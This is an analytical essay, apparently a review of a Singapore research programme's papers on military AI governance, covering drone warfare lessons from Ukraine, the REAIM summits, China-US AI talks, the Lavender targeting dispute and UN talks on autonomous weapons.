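In January 2023, less than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, Raska, Bitzinger and Wichuta Teeratanabodee published a workshop report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. By August 2025, Raska was most interested in how the Russian and Ukrainian armies learned. In RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), he argued that new methods of drone warfare spread through networks of inventive practitioners who adapt as they fight, rather than through orders from above.

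This is awkward for Singapore, where the defence minister had just announced that every recruit would learn to operate drones in basic training from July 2025. That order came from above, but it may still be a good one, since people can't improvise with equipment they have never used. Small drones may also suit conscripts better than the complicated networks Loo worried about, because a soldier can learn to fly one fairly quickly. But Ukrainian units see within days whether an idea works, and they have a strong reason to copy the ones that do. A peacetime army has neither advantage, and Raska recognises that the hard part is making this kind of learning permanent in the SAF.

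In his October 2026 article, Raska makes the point as a more general warning. Drones and software can change within months, while doctrine, procurement and force structure take years, so defence ministries may "bolt AI" onto the way their forces already fight. Western forces in particular remain attached to large platforms and hierarchical command, and often treat new equipment as if it were innovation. AI might then speed up what they already do without anyone asking whether it still works.

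Technology companies move faster than governments, but they bring their own commercial priorities and create new dependencies, so Raska argues that defence organisations must keep the authority to decide what they need and which risks are acceptable. This may be difficult in practice, because a ministry without the expertise to build a system may also be unable to judge one.

### Whether it is a revolution

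Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has argued against claims of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) since the 1990s. His book *Military Power* (2004) attributes success in land warfare since 1918 mainly to how well troops use cover, spread out, and combine movement with covering fire. New weapons do heavy damage to forces that do this badly, but have much less effect on forces that do it well. In a 2023 essay he applied the argument to Ukraine. Both sides had drones and precision weapons, yet some offensives broke through and others failed, much as in earlier wars. The heavy tank losses also had a precedent at Amiens in 1918, where almost all of Britain's tanks were out of action within days.

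Paddy Walker and Elke Schwarz raise similar doubts about AI in *Episode 8*, a podcast from the British defence institute RUSI. They argue that companies often market AI systems as revolutionary although their effectiveness in the field is uncertain. They point to limited data, technical vulnerabilities and the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together. Better models should ease some of these problems, but not the lack of data about future wars.

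The best reply is that gradual change can still add up to a revolution. Navies took decades to move from wood and sail to metal and turbines, one of Krepinevich's own examples. The war in Ukraine has also changed since Biddle's essay. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Ukraine had made its drone forces a separate branch of the military the year before. This combination of new technology in large numbers and new organisation comes closer to Krepinevich's definition than the 3G SAF's untested networks do.

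Those who agree with Biddle can answer that the front has moved slowly and that both armies have responded to the drones by digging in, dispersing and jamming their signals, as his theory predicts competent troops would. The drones are also better evidence for a revolution in cheap precision weapons than for one in AI, since human pilots have steered most of them.

Harvey Sapolsky (2012), an American scholar of defence policy, wrote in *Contemporary Military Innovation*, a book review, that the RMA was still only anticipated because nobody had fully proven it in battle against a capable opponent. Ukraine has since tested cheap drones against such an opponent. In Gaza, Israel used AI targeting on a large scale, but against a much weaker enemy. The super-OODA loop would need a harder test, in which two capable opponents both relied on AI to run their command systems and each tried to deceive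 the other's systems.

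## The programme's work on rules for military AI

Raska warned that AI could leave commanders too little time to notice its mistakes. His colleagues in the programme have asked whether states can agree in advance on limits to its use. They call this subject governance. The term covers non-binding norms, which are standards of conduct that states promise to follow but can drop without breaking the law, and arms control, meaning agreed limits on the weapons states build or use. It also covers continued talks between states and efforts to work out how existing law applies to new weapons. The most relevant law is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

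Most of this work since 2023 has been about AI. RSIS also lists a paper by Wichuta Teeratanabodee on public-private partnerships in outer space and one by Manoj Harjani on Singapore's national quantum strategy.

### The first REAIM summit

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The UN already had talks on autonomous weapons, and the two governments wanted to discuss other military uses of AI as well. At the first summit, in The Hague, more than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action". In it, they invited all states to draw up national strategies for responsible military AI, train people and share information. They also acknowledged that armed forces risk falling behind their rivals if they adopt AI late, and risk causing unintended harm if they adopt it before proper testing.

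The programme ran a panel and a workshop at the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), according to RSIS's *The REAIM Summit*. A month later, Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, found three faults in the summit's Call to Action. It contained no concrete plans, and it treated military AI as one thing, although killer robots need different rules from logistics software. Governments had also drafted it without the companies and civil society groups whose involvement they said was essential.

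She proposed that states bring national roadmaps to the next summit so that others could check their progress. This was her most useful suggestion, because without a roadmap nobody can tell whether a state that endorsed the document has acted on it.

### Talks between China and the United States

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on the risks of AI. China-US Focus reported that the talks produced no decisions or joint statement. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Harjani argued that the meeting still set a useful precedent and that the next round should deal with human control over nuclear weapons. The United States had committed to such control in 2022 and was urging China to do the same. Harjani thought the matter urgent because China's arsenal had grown from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about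 500, though the United States still had 3,708.

That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Harjani had picked the right subject, although American officials were already pressing for it. He was also right that a second Trump administration might let the talks lapse. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, direct engagement on AI safety stopped for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose rather narrowly, saying the two sides would discuss how to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

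The Lima understanding covered only nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI would be broader but much vaguer, because "involved" could describe both an officer who spends an hour checking a target and one who approves it after a few seconds.

### Lavender and the trouble with "killer robots"

The difference between those two officers is central to the dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Citing anonymous insiders, +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, alleged that people merely rubber-stamp the system's choices. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. *Lavender's Impact* (Harjani, 2024) noted that The Guardian had cast doubt on this denial by pointing to a 2023 conference talk in which an Israeli officer described a similar tool. Outsiders could not check either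 account.

Harjani thought that states needed an arms control agreement on AI but would not get one soon. The major powers had little reason to accept limits, trust between China and the United States was poor, and governments would find it hard to separate AI from their disputes over Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea. Private companies had also done most of the development of AI, which was not true of nuclear weapons. He therefore recommended a more modest start, with the European Union and others helping South and Southeast Asian states build the expertise to regulate military AI.

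He also pointed out that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender. Mei Ching Liu, a former criminal lawyer, developed this point later that month in *Military AI Governance* (Liu, 2024). She defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lavender leaves the decision to attack to a person, so Liu classes it as a decision-support system. Its developers allegedly trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it used intercepted messages, social media and other intelligence to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group.

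The two kinds of system raise different legal problems. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be unclear whether the commander, the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer is responsible. With a decision-support system, there is a human decision-maker to hold responsible, but that person may have deferred to the software without understanding its recommendation. Liu also gave the counterargument that decision-support systems can help commanders comply with the law, for example by estimating the harm to civilians from different means of attack. She thought the campaign against "killer robots" had drawn so much attention to autonomous weapons that governments were neglecting decision-support systems, which armies were likely to use more.

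Her distinction also suggests a loophole. An armed force could take an autonomous weapon and add a screen on which an officer approves each target. If the officer always approves within seconds, very little has changed for the people under attack, but the system no longer fits the definition. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons might encourage this kind of nominal control.

### The arms control conference of November 2024

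The programme took up these problems at its fourth annual conference, in Singapore on 7 and 8 November 2024. RSIS's *Navigating Uncertainty* (2025) records two workshops and four panels; the panels covered arms control in general, military AI, cyberspace and outer space.

In his keynote address, Flávio Soares Damico, a Brazilian ambassador, gave an economic explanation for why arms control is difficult. He argued that an arms industry, whose main customer is the government, can measure how much government spending it would lose through disarmament. The public gains security from disarmament but can't easily put a value on it, so it lobbies less. Countries with powerful arms industries therefore tend to resist limits, and less armed countries tend to ask for them.

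The panel on military AI judged existing humanitarian law insufficient. The panellists said the Global South wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons, while the Global North preferred voluntary rules. But fewer than 20 states from the Global South regularly contributed to the UN talks, so the panel's account may describe the most active governments better than the South as a whole. The panellists also thought it would be hard to negotiate a treaty outside the existing UN forum. In the workshops, participants named strategic competition and the civilian uses of the same technologies as the most critical barriers to arms control.

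Brigadier-General Ng Pak Shun of Singapore's defence ministry closed the conference by calling for openness to norms, principles, best practices, codes of conduct and political declarations, none of which is legally binding. The ministry's part in the event is relevant context for the programme's papers on the subject, which regularly recommend a leading role for Singapore.

The programme's page also lists an Asia-Pacific consultation on humanitarian law and autonomous weapons, from 11 to 13 February 2025, but not its organiser, participants or conclusions.

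### The Blueprint and what became of it

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that was more specific than the Call to Action. Harjani picked out three of the Blueprint's points in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025): states should keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, review the legality of military AI, and look after the data it depends on.

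The second point builds on an existing duty. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Only a few have the capacity to do this, and the protocol doesn't tell them how. AI makes the task harder because it is not a countable object like a missile, and the same software may have many uses. (A reviewer might approve a program for sorting drone footage, for example, and have to start again when the army connects it to artillery.)

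Harjani mainly complained that states had promised no money or staff and had no guidance on how to put the Blueprint into practice. Teeratanabodee had made a similar criticism two years earlier. States also stressed in the Blueprint's text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, that efforts on responsible AI do not hamper military research and development, which made it fairly easy to endorse. Harjani proposed that the five co-hosts, including Singapore, should each lead a working group. Endorsing states could pay the summits' expert commission to support these groups, and regional meetings could adapt the work to local needs.

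That commission, for which Raska wrote his policy note, is the Global Commission on REAIM, or GC REAIM. The Dutch foreign ministry launched it at the first summit. Its final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), contains five main recommendations:

- Base military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.
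- Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Set up a permanent forum for dialogue.
- Create a network of experts to help states build their capacity.

States took up only the first two at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani and Liu attributed the omissions to nuclear-armed states' dislike of any conditions on their arsenals and to the cost of new institutions. They also gave figures on how support for the process has changed.

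| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40, by late February | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the third summit, and fewer than half had endorsed its document three weeks later. This undercuts the claim in *Military AI Governance in 2024* (Harjani, 2025) that REAIM's success had nudged the superpowers in a positive direction. Harjani's evidence was that both had voted for a UN resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. But a vote for a general resolution commits a government to little, and in 2026 neither superpower would endorse even a voluntary document. The paper's broader argument has held up much better. Harjani wrote that 2024 had brought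 progress on norms but hardly any on binding rules, and that norms alone could not impose enforceable limits.

### Where Southeast Asian states differ

In January 2025, Harjani wrote that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had not seriously addressed military AI. A month later, its defence ministers adopted a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence. In *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman (2025) urged the region's armed forces to work out the next steps before the ministers met again that November. RSIS published the paper, but Abdul Rahman was not on the programme's staff list in mid-2026. Practical cooperation has been easier to find in the related field of cybersecurity. Singapore arranged to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise in July 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026).

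ASEAN's members differ widely on the rules. Only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, and only Singapore had joined a separate American declaration on military AI. Four members (Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore) are full parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN holds talks on autonomous weapons.

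The Philippines supports a binding instrument. Thailand, which attends only as an observer, joined a call for negotiations in September 2025, soon after a border conflict with Cambodia that involved armed drones. Singapore, Australia, Britain and Canada backed a rival statement that did not call for negotiations. In *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, Liu (2025) argues that the absent states have more at stake than they may realise. Depending on the definition, new rules might cover the automatic guns that protect Vietnamese frigates from missiles, or the loitering munitions that interest Indonesia and Malaysia.

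### The UN talks

A group of governmental experts has led the UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2017, as SIPRI notes. Its revised mandate was only to formulate elements that an instrument might contain, as Liu (2025) explains in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Harjani overstated this mandate in 2024 when she wrote that the group was to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The 2026 target for a treaty came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and Harjani correctly expected states to miss it.

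Much of the argument was over definitions. Some states objected to the word "lethal", since humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. In September 2025 they seemed ready to accept the word in return for a broad definition that included injury and property damage. By March 2026 that compromise was in trouble, because the states that wanted the word were pressing to limit it to effects on people. States also disagreed about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Critics called it ambiguous and said humanitarian law had never defined it, while supporters replied that new weapons might require new law. The loophole described above depends largely on how states settle this point.

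Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, blamed the deadlock partly on geopolitical tension, which had worsened because armies were already using such weapons. In February 2026, for example, the United States attacked Iran with a drone that flies to its target autonomously and explodes on impact. They also blamed arms-exporting states' interest in avoiding limits on innovation, much as Damico had argued.

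*A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (Liu, August 2026) explains why opponents of a treaty, including Israel, Russia and the United States, might still want the talks to continue. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a new protocol, even after years of negotiation. If the talks collapsed, the treaty's supporters could move to the General Assembly or hold their own conference, where a two-thirds majority might be enough. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way in 14 months. Opponents therefore do best if the talks continue without reaching agreement.

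The CCW's review conference in November went much as she expected. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's reporting. After an all-night session, they accepted a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will run until 2028.

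### Binding or voluntary rules

The case for binding rules starts from a shared fear. Each government might prefer that everyone limit military AI, but none wants to limit its own while an enemy goes ahead. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". A voluntary promise does little to remove the fear, because the enemy can drop it at any time. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents and then declined the third without breaking any legal obligation.

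A treaty removes the fear only if states can check that others are obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's permission may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for permission. Participants at the programme's conference identified verification as a particular difficulty with such technologies. Harjani's paper on Lavender treats a binding agreement as necessary before states can usefully develop verification, but doesn't explain how verification would work.

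Some governments say they need no new rules of either kind. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* reports that Israel, Russia and the United States consider existing international law adequate. That law is binding and already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. But it gives little guidance on how much a commander must understand about a recommendation before acting on it, which is the problem Lavender raises.

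Supporters of voluntary rules can argue that governments agree on them faster and can apply them to decision-support systems, which the treaty talks leave out. Liu adds that a political declaration may prepare the ground for a later treaty. The choice is also less stark than campaigners sometimes suggest. According to Creutz's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), most states have called for regulation, while civil society groups want a pre-emptive ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that talk of "ban or bust" may hide points on which states already agree.

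Until 2026, the best argument for the voluntary route was that it kept at least one superpower involved. That argument has been weaker since A Coruña, and the November conference showed that the consensus route to a treaty is no more promising. Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one among themselves, but probably without the main producers of autonomous weapons, just as China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of the mine ban. They would also risk losing states that insist on negotiating within the CCW or have not taken a side, and Liu counts Singapore among the undecided.
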